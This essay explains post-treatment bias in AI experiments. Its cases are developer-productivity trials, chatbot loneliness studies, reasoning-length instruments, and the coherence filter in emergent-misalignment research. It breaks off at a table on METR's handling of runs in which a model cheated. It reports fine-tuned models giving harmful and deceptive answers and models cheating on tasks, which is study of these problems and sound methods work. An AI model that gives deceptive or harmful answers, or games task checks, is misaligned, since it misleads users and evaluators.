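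METR distrusts its own numbers mainly because some developers avoided working without AI. Some declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI and twenty without. These choices came before tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Other developers submitted tasks but were then less likely to complete those assigned to the no-AI arm, and one completed none of his or her tasks in that arm.

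The difference between the two is easiest to see in an invented example. Half of all tasks take one hour without AI, and AI cuts them by 25%. The other half take five hours without AI, and AI cuts them by 75%. Now remove four-fifths of the long tasks, either from the pool before the coin flip or from the AI-disallowed arm after it:

| Tasks in the data | Average without AI | Average with AI | Apparent reduction |
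|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 3.00 hours | 1.00 hour | 67% |
| Developers withhold long tasks before assignment | 1.67 hours | 0.83 hours | 50% |
| Developers abandon long AI-disallowed tasks after assignment | 1.67 hours | 1.00 hour | 40% |

The 50% estimate is unbiased for tasks like the submitted ones, because the coin flip still divides those tasks fairly. It is wrong only if someone applies it to all the work that developers do. The 40% figure compares a full set of AI-allowed tasks with a set of AI-disallowed tasks that has lost most of its long ones, so it is not the effect on any set of tasks.

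Adjusting for the forecast can partly correct for abandoned tasks. If the forecast identified the long tasks perfectly, comparing long tasks with long tasks and short with short would recover the 75% and the 25%. But it can't correct for trouble that developers discovered only after they had started, and there could be a lot of such trouble, since forecasts correlate with actual times at around 0.6. Withheld tasks don't bias the comparison among submitted tasks, but adjusting that comparison can't reveal an effect on tasks that never entered the trial.

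METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain. This assumes that the missing developers and tasks would have benefited more than those in the sample. The first trial partly supports this assumption, because AI did better on tasks where developers had forecast a larger speedup. But the same developers expected a large speedup overall and got a slowdown. People who refuse to work without AI expect a lot from it, but they may gain less than they think.

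METR is considering several new designs. Giving developers a fixed set of tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit, but make the trial somewhat less realistic. Shorter trials with higher pay might reduce both kinds of selection. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would remove the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects it to make recruitment more selective and the estimates less precise.

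Some problems come from using task time as the outcome. Developers who run several AI agents at once find it hard to say how long any one task took, and some choose different work when they have AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked how much more value people create with AI instead of how much faster they work. That question allows for changes in the mix of tasks, but the answers are self-reported and the survey had no control arm. The first trial showed that such reports can be far from measured times.

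### A reanalysis and its assumptions

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous forum author TFD (2026) uses METR's published data from the second trial to estimate how much selection might matter. The estimated speedup is 6% over the whole sample. It is 12% for tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the others. In another model that gives each developer a separate effect, the largest estimated speedup for any developer is 25%.

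The forecast time saving is a legitimate moderator because developers stated it before assignment. The one-hour cutoff is more doubtful. The author first tried the raw difference between the forecasts, got odd results, and settled on an hour after finding that higher thresholds produced larger contrasts. This is the specification search that Lin warns about, and the author openly aims for high numbers and gives no measure of uncertainty. A saving in minutes also depends on task length. A 50-minute task can't qualify even if the developer expects AI to do nearly all of it, while a ten-hour task qualifies with an expected saving of 10%, so the contrast may partly reflect task length.

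To allow for selection, the post assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing. It assumes that the effect on the missing tasks is 13% rather than 6%, because the two groups of tasks differ by 7 points, and the average is 9.5%. It then assigns the missing developers the effect of the best developer in the sample, which averages 28.5% after the same adjustment for tasks. The mean of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%, and the post reports 20%, working from unrounded estimates.

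Most of that result comes from the assumption about developers. The measured moderator alone moves the estimate from 6% to 9.5%, and that calculation probably overstates the share of tasks that are missing. METR's 30% to 50% was the share of developers who held back *some* tasks, and METR thinks selection affects a minority of both tasks and developers. The largest of 57 noisy estimates is also likely to be too high, although the model reduces this problem by pulling individual estimates towards the average. The author says the 20% is not a best guess and the method cannot truly correct for selection.

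In another respect, the calculation may be too cautious. It assumes that withheld tasks resemble submitted tasks for which developers forecast a large time saving, but developers withheld some tasks because the saving was too large to give up. A task that takes two hours with AI and twenty without may have few counterparts in the data. METR could ask developers to list the tasks they withhold, with the same two forecasts for each, to see how far those tasks fall outside the observed range. To learn the effect of AI on those tasks, METR would have to persuade developers to submit at least some of them for random assignment, perhaps by paying more for them.

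## Chatbot use and reasoning length: treatment received versus treatment assigned

An experimenter can give participants a chatbot, but the participants decide how long to talk to it. A researcher can ask a model for long reasoning, but it may write three steps or thirty. Medical researchers call the amount that a unit actually receives its dose. Analysts want to know whether a larger dose has a larger effect, and their data usually include the dose. But the dose is post-treatment, like the developers' Cursor hours, so comparing people who had high and low doses is an observational study, even if they all took part in a randomized trial.

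### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions. The conditions combined three forms of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal and non-personal). The researchers measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

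Assignment changed how much people used the chatbot. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, about 42% more than with text. The effects on well-being were small. Personal topics slightly raised loneliness compared with open-ended conversation and tended to lower dependence. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but less so among heavy users. Participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the start, but since everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether their loneliness would have fallen without one.

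The result that drew the most attention was that people who spent more time using ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot at the end of the trial, and socialized less. Fang and colleagues describe this as a correlation, but Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier."

That could be true, but the trial did not assign anyone to use the chatbot more or less. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so loneliness may increase use. Controlling for loneliness at the start removes only part of this problem, because a questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly and people's lives change over four weeks. Analysing each person's change in loneliness would remove stable differences between people, but a breakup in the second week, for example, may make someone both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot.

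### Holding minutes fixed

Heavy use also complicates the comparison between voice and text. Fang and colleagues controlled for minutes of use when they estimated the effects of the three forms of ChatGPT, even though the form affected how long people used it.

An invented example shows what this can do. Suppose that neither voice nor minutes has any effect on loneliness. Half of the participants have a bad month and the other half an ordinary one. In the text arm, people talk to the chatbot for 8 minutes a day in a bad month and 3 minutes in an ordinary one. They finish with loneliness scores of 2.6 and 2.0. In the voice arm everyone talks for 2 minutes longer, with the same scores:

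| | Text: minutes | Voice: minutes | Final loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 3 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Bad month | 8 | 10 | 2.6 |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **7.5** | **2.3** |

Both arms average 2.3, so a direct comparison correctly shows no effect. But within each arm, loneliness rises by 0.6 over 5 minutes, or 0.12 per minute. A regression that controls for minutes therefore predicts that voice users will be 0.12 × 2 = 0.24 points less lonely than text users who talk for the same time. This is because voice users need less of a reason to talk for 8 minutes than text users, who talk that long when they are having a bad month.

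In the real trial, this bias would make voice look better than it is, to the extent that loneliness drives use. The reported advantage of voice is in the direction of this bias but may still be real, and comparing the arms without minutes in the regression would test it better. The finding that the advantage shrinks among heavy users has a further problem, because it treats minutes as a moderator.

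Loneliness at the start of the trial is a possible moderator, since the assigned chatbot can't have changed it. An analyst could test whether voice helps people who began the trial lonely more than it helps others. Chatbot use before the trial could also be a moderator, and is more relevant to readers' questions about heavy users.

The timing of a measurement matters more than its label, though. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness at the start, but took their "initial" measurements of dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week. If a voice made people dependent in the first few days and their dependence then stayed level, controlling for the "initial" score would remove most of the effect.

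### Trials that assign or fix the amount of use

In a later trial at Google DeepMind, everyone had sessions of about the same length. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In the control arm, the model kept no information between sessions. In the memory arm, it received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, and in the survey arm, a summary of a questionnaire all participants had completed before the study.

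Fixing the session length removes most of the variation in minutes of use, so researchers are less tempted to treat heavy use as a moderator. The questionnaire on personality, life events and personal circumstances provides many proper moderators. How much participants told the model during the sessions is a dose, not a moderator, because it determines how much information is available to the model in the memory arm. People who feel comfortable with the model will probably disclose more. The final survey also asked participants how well they felt the AI knew them, which is a manipulation check and not a moderator either.

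Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the AI seemed. Personalisation was randomized, but exposure was not, so differences between day one and day five could also come from the daily change of topic or from answering the same questions repeatedly. Assigning some people to one session and others to five would test the effect of exposure directly. The sample also appears to include only people who finished every session, since the 992 participants had 4,960 conversations, exactly five each. If personalisation affected who dropped out, the arms would no longer be fully comparable.

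Other trials are more informative because they use a different control group or assign a different kind of dose. Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment by Kirk and colleagues (2025) that randomized how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, and found some effects on attachment. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared a supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen human peer. The human was better at reducing loneliness, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The 296 participants were in their first semester at university, when loneliness may well change by itself. Unlike the ChatGPT trial, this one therefore had a third group, which wrote one sentence a day in a journal for two weeks (PsyPost, *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*).

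To find out whether heavy use makes people lonely, researchers would need to randomize the amount of use. PsyPost's *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* describes one way to do this, in a social media trial. Researchers told one group to stay under an hour a day and gave the other no instructions. The first group cut its use by 78 minutes a day, about half, and became less lonely than the control group. Surveys that follow people over time can at least show whether they use chatbots more before or after they become lonelier. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes one that followed 2,149 people through four waves over 12 months. However, a breakup between two waves could still increase both chatbot use and loneliness.

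### Requested and actual reasoning length

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps usually help. But *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. The meaning of such a curve depends on how the lengths were determined. If they are the lengths a model happened to produce, accuracy can fall at the long end even if long reasoning does no harm, because hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers.

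Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one task, the prompt states that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probability puzzles, and asks how many fruits you have. The researchers studied reasoning length in two ways:

- In the controlled setup they requested different amounts of reasoning, with keywords from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and a maximum number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or with a model's built-in low, medium and high settings. They then compared accuracy between the requested budgets.
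- In the natural setup they did not mention a budget. They sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy between the ranks.

The requested budget is a treatment, while response length is a post-treatment variable. The natural setup controls for question difficulty, because every question contributes one response to each length rank, but it doesn't control for differences between attempts at the same question. If a model starts working on an irrelevant puzzle, its response will probably be both longer and wrong. The mistake may then have caused the extra length, so stopping the model earlier wouldn't necessarily have produced the right answer.

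The natural and controlled setups sometimes give different results. With five irrelevant puzzles in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy falls from 70% for its shortest natural responses to 30% for its longest, but it does not decline in the controlled setup. On logic-grid puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini is more accurate with a larger reasoning budget but less accurate in its longer natural responses. On the fruit-counting task, Claude Opus 4's accuracy falls from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both setups, which is better evidence that asking for more reasoning lowers accuracy on that task.

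In the controlled setup, a larger budget increased DeepSeek R1's actual reasoning length only modestly, so its stable accuracy doesn't prove that length is harmless. Gema and colleagues include the natural setup because they reasonably worry that the budget instructions themselves might affect the answers. The natural setup avoids this problem but gives up control over length. Its results are most useful for prediction. A developer could treat an unusually long response as a warning that the answer may be wrong, whatever the cause.

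### The instrumental-variable ratio

Developers often need only the effect of the requested budget, because they can set the budget but not the number of steps. To estimate the effect of the steps themselves, an analyst can use instrumental-variable estimation, with the assignment as the instrument. This method uses only the variation in steps that the assignment created.

Suppose researchers randomly instruct a model to reason briefly (Z = 0) or at length (Z = 1). D is the number of steps it takes and Y its accuracy:

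Y = α + βD + U

Here β is the effect of one more step and U is everything else that affects accuracy, such as the difficulty of the question and whether the attempt started well. An ordinary regression of Y on D gives the wrong β because D is correlated with U. Taking averages in both arms and subtracting gives

E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = β × (E[D | Z=1] − E[D | Z=0]) + (E[U | Z=1] − E[U | Z=0])

If the assignment is random and the instruction affects accuracy only through the number of steps, the last bracket is zero. Dividing by the difference in steps then gives

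β = (E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[D | Z=1] − E[D | Z=0])

Suppose the long instruction raises the average number of steps from 4 to 8 and lowers accuracy from 70% to 66%. The estimate is (66 − 70) / (8 − 4) = −1 percentage point per step.

The actual step counts can suggest the opposite. Suppose that half of the runs in each arm are careful and the other half hasty, and careful runs take more steps:

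| Runs | Brief instruction | Long instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 2 steps, 60% correct | 6 steps, 56% correct |
| Careful | 6 steps, 80% correct | 10 steps, 76% correct |
| **Average** | **4 steps, 70% correct** | **8 steps, 66% correct** |

Each additional step lowers accuracy by one point in both kinds of run, but a regression of accuracy on steps gives +2 points per step over all four groups and +5 within either arm. These estimates are positive because long runs are more often careful, and careful runs are 24 points more accurate at the same number of steps. The ratio gives the correct −1 because both arms contain the same share of careful runs.

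### Compliers and assumptions

When the effect of a step differs between runs, the ratio is an average that gives weight only to runs whose length the instruction changed. Suppose half of the runs take 4 steps whatever the instruction, while the other half go from 4 to 12. The average still goes from 4 to 8. The whole 4-point loss in accuracy comes from the runs that responded, which statisticians call compliers, so they must have lost 8 points over 8 extra steps. The estimate of −1 applies to them and doesn't show how lengthening the other runs would affect accuracy. This interpretation also assumes that the long instruction doesn't shorten any runs.

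The most demanding assumption, called the exclusion restriction, is that the instruction acts only through length. If 2 of the 4 lost points come from the wording, perhaps because it makes the model look for a trick in an easy question, the true effect of length is −0.5, not −1. Random assignment can't prevent this error because it balances only what existed before the instruction.

The error is larger when the instruction changes the dose only slightly. If the instruction adds half a step instead of four, a direct effect of 2 points distorts the estimate by 4 points per step, and a standard error of 1 point in the accuracy difference becomes 2 points per step. An instrument therefore needs to change the dose a lot and affect accuracy only through the dose.

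In the ChatGPT trial, the engaging voice raised use by 1.81 minutes a day compared with text, so an analyst could use it as an instrument for minutes, but the estimated effect of minutes on loneliness would be misleading because a warm voice may also affect loneliness in other ways. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, session length was about the same in every arm, so assignment can't serve as an instrument for minutes. Personalisation might serve as an instrument for how well participants feel the AI knows them, but it could also affect participants by improving the advice.

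The social media trial comes closer to meeting the assumption. If participants spent the extra time with friends, that wouldn't violate the assumption, because seeing friends would be a result of using social media less. But people told to cut down may also expect to feel better and answer the loneliness questions accordingly. A chatbot trial that assigned everyone the same chatbot but different daily limits would have a similar weakness.

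In Gema and colleagues' controlled setup, "ultrathink" may change how a model approaches a question as well as how long it reasons. The lowest budget switches reasoning off for some models, so comparing it with the others doesn't isolate the effect of length. Because actual length changes only slightly, any direct effect of the wording would be magnified in an estimate of length's effect.

### A sign reversal in a 2026 preprint

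*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) reports opposite results for assigned and actual reasoning length. The single-author preprint from June 2026 tests the theory that long reasoning hurts on questions that can't be settled. Seven models answered 45 questions under each of five instructions, which ranged from answering directly to reasoning in about 15 steps. Each combination had five runs, so every question appears equally often under each instruction.

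Bogdan counted "cannot be determined" as the correct answer to 31 of the questions. The other 14 were simple arithmetic and probability questions. Question type is a proper moderator because Bogdan fixed it in advance. Accuracy on the 31 questions was 77.1% when the models answered directly and 12.7 points lower on average when they had to reason. On the other 14, reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

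In Bogdan's main regression, the estimated interaction between question type and assigned reasoning is −0.69 on the log-odds scale, so reasoning hurts more on the unsettled questions. When the number of steps actually taken replaces the assignment, the interaction becomes +0.42, as if longer reasoning helped on those questions. Using the assigned instruction as an instrument for the number of steps gives −0.53. Because the step counts are standardized, the signs of the last two coefficients can be compared directly with that of −0.69, but their sizes cannot.

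Before collecting the data, Bogdan had switched the main analysis from actual to assigned length because the model determines the number of steps while it answers. The reversal fits that explanation, although the data don't show which differences between runs caused it. The estimate also depends on how length is counted. When Bogdan counts paragraphs instead of sentences, the interaction with actual length is −0.39 without an instrument.

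The instrumental-variable estimate has problems too. One instruction demands a single line and no other text, while another asks the model to reason carefully and consider multiple angles. These instructions change more than length. A rough check is to calculate a separate ratio for each reasoning instruction against direct answers. The average step counts below come from Bogdan's pilot, which used ten questions and one small model, Mistral-7B, so the ratios are only indicative:

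| Instruction | Steps in pilot | Accuracy on unsettled questions | Change per extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 77.1% | |
| Three steps or fewer | 5 | 66.5% | −2.7 points |
| About seven steps | 10 | 64.7% | −1.4 points |
| About fifteen steps, multiple angles | 15 | 64.4% | −0.9 points |
| Step by step, no limit | 7 | 62.1% | −2.5 points |

If each step had the same effect and the instructions acted only through length, the four ratios would agree apart from noise. But most of the loss appears as soon as the models reason at all, and going from 5 steps to 15 adds only 2 points to the loss, which could be chance. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about whether to ask for reasoning than about how much to ask for.

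Even the effect of asking models to reason is less certain than the main result suggests. When Bogdan lets the effect of reasoning differ between questions, the interaction shrinks to −0.47 and the probability that it is negative falls to 93.5%, just below Bogdan's preset 95% threshold. The three Qwen models show a clear negative interaction, but one of the smallest models, Phi-3.5, shows a positive one. Also, the score that falls when models reason is their rate of abstention, which is not always the same as accuracy. For example, one of the preprint's questions is whether remote work will exceed 40% of knowledge work in OECD countries by 2030. A model that reasons its way to "no" may be making a sensible forecast, but it would lose the point.

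To isolate the effect of length, researchers could give every run the same instruction, stop the reasoning after a randomly chosen number of steps, and then ask for the answer. The stopping point would be independent of the question's difficulty and the attempt's quality. Runs that finish before their stopping point should stay in the analysis under their assigned length, because dropping them would again select runs by how long the model would reason if not stopped.

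## Emergent misalignment and METR's time horizon: discarding runs after the fact

When a model rambles or cheats, researchers often discard the run before computing the overall result. In the developer trials, tasks went missing because people abandoned them. Here the researchers remove the runs, but the model's behaviour still determines which ones, so the comparison can go wrong in the same way. The remedy depends on whether a discarded run has a result. An incoherent answer arguably has none, but a run that passed a test by cheating does, and researchers have to decide how to count it.

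### Insecure code and the coherence filter

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The users in these examples never asked for insecure code, and the assistant didn't warn them about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. When they trained a control model on nearly the same code, but with the user explaining that it was for teaching, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. *Nature* published a journal version in January 2026.

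The treatment in this experiment is the training dataset. To measure the outcome, a second language model acts as a judge and scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) keep the original work's cutoffs, so an answer is coherent if its coherence score is above 50 and misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. They exclude incoherent answers from the misalignment rate.

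*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on the selected questions, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the journal version.

The choice of questions affects the measured rate of misalignment, and it is a legitimate moderator because the experimenter controls the wording. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat data. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 22.3% for a mixture with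 only 20% insecure code.

Fine-tuning, however, can change coherence. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that induce misalignment, and the share of coherent answers fell in every model. The average drop across datasets was 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 23 for Ministral-3-14B, but only 0.1 for Qwen3.8-27B. They acknowledge that where coherence drops a lot, they measure misalignment on a smaller and possibly skewed set of answers.

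(The units here are trained models, not answers, and Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. Their confidence intervals therefore leave out the variation between training runs. Dubiński and colleagues trained at least three models on each mixture, which gives some idea of it.)

### Does an incoherent answer have an alignment score?

The usual defence of the filter is that gibberish can get a low alignment score without being harmful. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives this reason and says the same of refusals. It is a good reason, because gibberish doesn't advise anyone to do anything, and counting it as misaligned would confuse a damaged model with a malicious one. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also worry about this confusion, since fine-tuning can degrade a model's general abilities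 along with its behaviour.

If we accept this defence and say that an incoherent answer has no alignment, the effect Y(1) − Y(0) doesn't exist for any answer that would be incoherent in either arm, because at least one term is missing. Medical statisticians call this truncation by death. For example, a trial can't measure a drug's effect on patients' quality of life after a year if some of them have died by then. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes this from censoring, where the outcome exists but nobody recorded it. Better data collection could in principle fill in censored values, but it can't supply an outcome that doesn't exist.

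But incoherence is less clear-cut than death. Domingues and colleagues tell their judges that a coherence score of 50 describes an answer that more or less makes sense but seems confused. A confused answer that recommends poisoning someone is still misaligned. The judge can also be wrong about coherence. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the judge tended to mark short replies as incoherent until Domingues and colleagues showed it the earlier conversation. Discarding incoherent answers could therefore remove many good answers from a fine-tuned model that had only learned to be brief.

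Small scoring decisions can also matter a lot. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten distinct alignment scores, so answers often share a score, and the misalignment rate depends on whether an answer scoring exactly 30 counts as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers with different judges and rules for boundary cases, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%.

### Principal strata

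We can group answers by whether they would be coherent in each arm:

| Type of answer | Coherent in the control arm | Coherent in the treatment arm | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always coherent | Yes | Yes | Defined |
| Coherent only if untreated | Yes | No | Undefined |
| Coherent only if treated | No | Yes | Undefined |
| Never coherent | No | No | Undefined |

Statisticians call these groups principal strata. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) traces the idea to James Robins, who proposed in 1986 estimating effects among the people who would survive under either exposure. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin later named the strata.

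Although coherence is post-treatment, an answer's stratum is unaffected by treatment because it describes whether the answer would be coherent in each arm. The effect among always-coherent answers is therefore an ordinary causal effect for a subgroup, but we can't observe which answers belong to that subgroup. Coherent answers in the treatment arm may be always coherent or coherent only if treated, and coherent answers in the control arm may be always coherent or coherent only if untreated, so the usual filtered comparison is between two different mixtures.

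### Bounds from 100 answers in each arm

Suppose each arm has 100 answers. In the control arm, all 100 are coherent and 5 are misaligned. In the treatment arm, 70 are coherent, and 14 of those are misaligned. Among coherent answers, the misalignment rate is 5% in the control arm and 20% in the treatment arm, a difference of 15 points.

Since no control answer is incoherent, we can assume that the treatment only removes coherence and never adds it. The 70 coherent answers in the treatment arm are then all always coherent, and their misalignment rate is 14/70, or 20%. In the control arm about 70 of the 100 answers are always coherent and the other 30 would have become incoherent under treatment, but we don't know which 30. There are two extreme cases:

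- All 5 misaligned answers are among the 30. The always-coherent answers in the control arm then include no misaligned ones, and the effect is 20 − 0 = 20 points.
- None of the 5 are among the 30. The control rate among always-coherent answers is then 5/70, or 7.1%, and the effect is 20 − 7.1 = 12.9 points.

The second case could easily arise. The 5 misaligned answers might all be replies to open-ended questions about power or money, while fine-tuning makes the model incoherent only on factual questions. Filtering would then remove factual questions from the treatment arm but not the control arm, where they lower the average.

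These are called trimming bounds, because the analyst trims the larger group to the size of the smaller one in the most and least favourable ways. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives them for the opposite situation, in which a treatment can only save lives. If all control answers are coherent, p is the coherent share in the treatment arm, m₁ is the misalignment rate among those coherent answers and m₀ is the rate in the control arm, the effect on always-coherent answers lies between

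m₁ − min(1, m₀/p) and m₁ − max(0, (m₀ − (1 − p))/p)

The 15 points from the filtered comparison lie inside the range of 12.9 to 20, so filtering does little harm here. But the range leaves out sampling error, which would widen it, and it depends heavily on the assumption that treatment only removes coherence. If 10 of the control answers were also incoherent, and treatment might have made those 10 coherent, there could be as few as 60 always-coherent answers in 100. At one extreme, 4 of these are misaligned in the treatment arm and 5 in the control arm. At the other, 14 are misaligned in the treatment arm and none in the control arm. The effect could then be anything from −1.7 to +23.3 points, and we could no longer say whether the training made the model worse.

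Yang and Ding (2018) note in *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity* that many such bounds are too wide to be useful. But both bounds equal m₁ when the control rate is zero and treatment can remove coherence but not add it. The comparison between the model trained on insecure code (20%) and the original GPT-4o (0%) is therefore fairly safe from this problem, since GPT-4o presumably wrote few incoherent answers. Comparisons between two fine-tuned models are less safe, because both may have lost coherence, and on different questions.

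### Counting incoherent answers as not misaligned

Another solution is to define an outcome for every answer, scoring it 1 if it is both coherent and misaligned and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives 14% in the treatment arm and 5% in the control arm, an effect of 9 percentage points. Random assignment is enough to estimate this effect without assumptions about strata, because no answers are discarded.

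A company deploying the model often needs a composite outcome like this, since it measures how often users would receive a coherent but harmful answer. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (Zehavi and Nevo, 2021) points out a weakness of composite outcomes, which is that they mix the treatment's effect on survival (here, coherence) with its effect on the outcome. Suppose that further training leaves only 20 coherent answers in 100, 12 of them misaligned. The composite rate falls from 14% to 12%, although 60% of the coherent answers are now misaligned. A developer could even reduce the composite rate to zero by training the model until none of its answers were coherent.

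For this reason, anyone who reports a composite should also report coherence separately. Nadaf uses a composite and does this for an intervention during fine-tuning that lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so the drop wasn't caused by the model becoming less coherent. Another of Nadaf's comparisons is harder to interpret. His models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8% of the time, which is the reverse of the original finding. With rates this low, a modest difference in coherence could account for part of the gap, as could the choice of judge.

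### Which published effects depend on the filter

Domingues and colleagues report figures that allow a rough calculation for a real model. None of their Qwen3-8B's answers expressed anti-human views before fine-tuning, and 23.5% of its coherent answers did afterwards. Because the rate before fine-tuning was zero, the bounds coincide, and losing a quarter of the answers does not change the estimate for always-coherent answers.

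Deception is another matter. Qwen3-8B already gave deceptive answers 56.4% of the time before fine-tuning, and afterwards the rate was 17.8 points higher. If we apply its average loss of coherence and assume that the original model was always coherent, the formula gives a range from about −3 to +34 points. (This is only indicative, since the loss of coherence on deception questions may differ from the average, and the calculation ignores refusals. If the original model was sometimes incoherent, the range would be even wider.)

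The effect would be near the bottom of that range only if nearly all the answers lost to incoherence were ones that the original model gave honestly, which seems unlikely. Across models, training on harmless answers to the same prompts lowered deception a little, while training on harmful answers raised it a lot. Still, the result for deception, unlike the result for anti-human views, depends on which answers were lost, and the reported confidence intervals don't show this difference.

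Domingues and colleagues tested other cutoffs, from 30 to 70 for coherence and from 10 to 50 for alignment, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is useful evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a cutoff of exactly 50, but weaker evidence about selection, because every analysis still discards answers based on their coherence.

Their design allows a better check because the original and fine-tuned models answer the same questions, ten times each. An analyst can compare coherent answers within each question and give the question the same weight in both arms, which prevents factual questions from disappearing from one arm only. Answers to the same question could still differ in ways that matter, for example if the model becomes incoherent whenever it starts on a harmful reply. To limit this, the analyst could use a separate set of runs to find questions that both models nearly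 always answer coherently, and estimate the effect on those. The result would apply only to those questions, but the analyst could identify which ones they are.

### Audit experiments and refusals

Political scientists have faced the same problem with unanswered emails in audit experiments, where researchers send officials identical requests under different names to see whether they discriminate. When White, Nathan and Faller asked US election officials about voter ID laws, senders with non-Latino white names got a reply 70.5% of the time and senders with Latino names 64.8%. The gap in reply rates is an ordinary causal effect. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, but friendliness is undefined when an official didn't reply.

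Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, argues that the average effect on friendliness doesn't exist for officials who would fail to reply to one of the names. He reanalysed the data in several ways:

| Comparison | Effect of a Latino name on friendliness (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | −3.5 | −7.5 to 0.5 |
| No reply counts as not friendly | −6.1 | −9.5 to −2.7 |
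| Matched pairs of officials who both replied | −5.6 | −10.4 to −0.7 |
| Bounds for officials who would always reply | −65.8 to 64.5 | −73.0 to 72.6 |

The bounds are almost useless. The matched pairs give a clearer answer, but only if both officials in each pair would also have replied to the other name, which no one can check. The composite in the second row is well defined and statistically significant, but it doesn't show that officials write less friendly replies to Latino senders. If we split the 6.1 points arithmetically, using the reply rates and the gap among replies, roughly 60% comes from the missing replies.

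The same issue arises whenever someone measures the quality of a model's answers only on the requests it doesn't refuse. Imagine 100 questions, half easy and half hard. The model's answers average 8 out of 10 on the easy questions and 5 on the hard ones, so the overall average is 6.5. A new system prompt makes the model refuse 30 of the hard questions and changes nothing else. The average quality of its answers rises to 7.1, although no answer has improved. If refusals count as 0, the average falls to 5.0, which is a fair description if the questions were harmless and users wanted answers.

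Scoring a refusal as zero isn't always appropriate. Domingues and colleagues count refusals as aligned for dangerous, abusive and anti-human content and for questions about weapons of mass destruction, so every coherent answer stays in those rates whether or not the model refuses. They exclude refusals for hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and discrimination, because a refusal gives no answer to compare with the reference. Those four rates therefore have both Coppock's problem and the coherence problem. Fine-tuning lowered the overall refusal rate by 6.3 points in Ministral-3-14B and raised it by 3.8 in Gemma-3-4B, so an analyst can't assume that it always moves refusals in the same direction.

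Researchers who work with models can again use separate runs to find the questions that both versions reliably answer. This wouldn't work with an election official, who would notice the second identical email.

### Cheating runs in METR's time horizon

METR measures the abilities of AI systems with a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half of the time. In June METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different numbers, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated:

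| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
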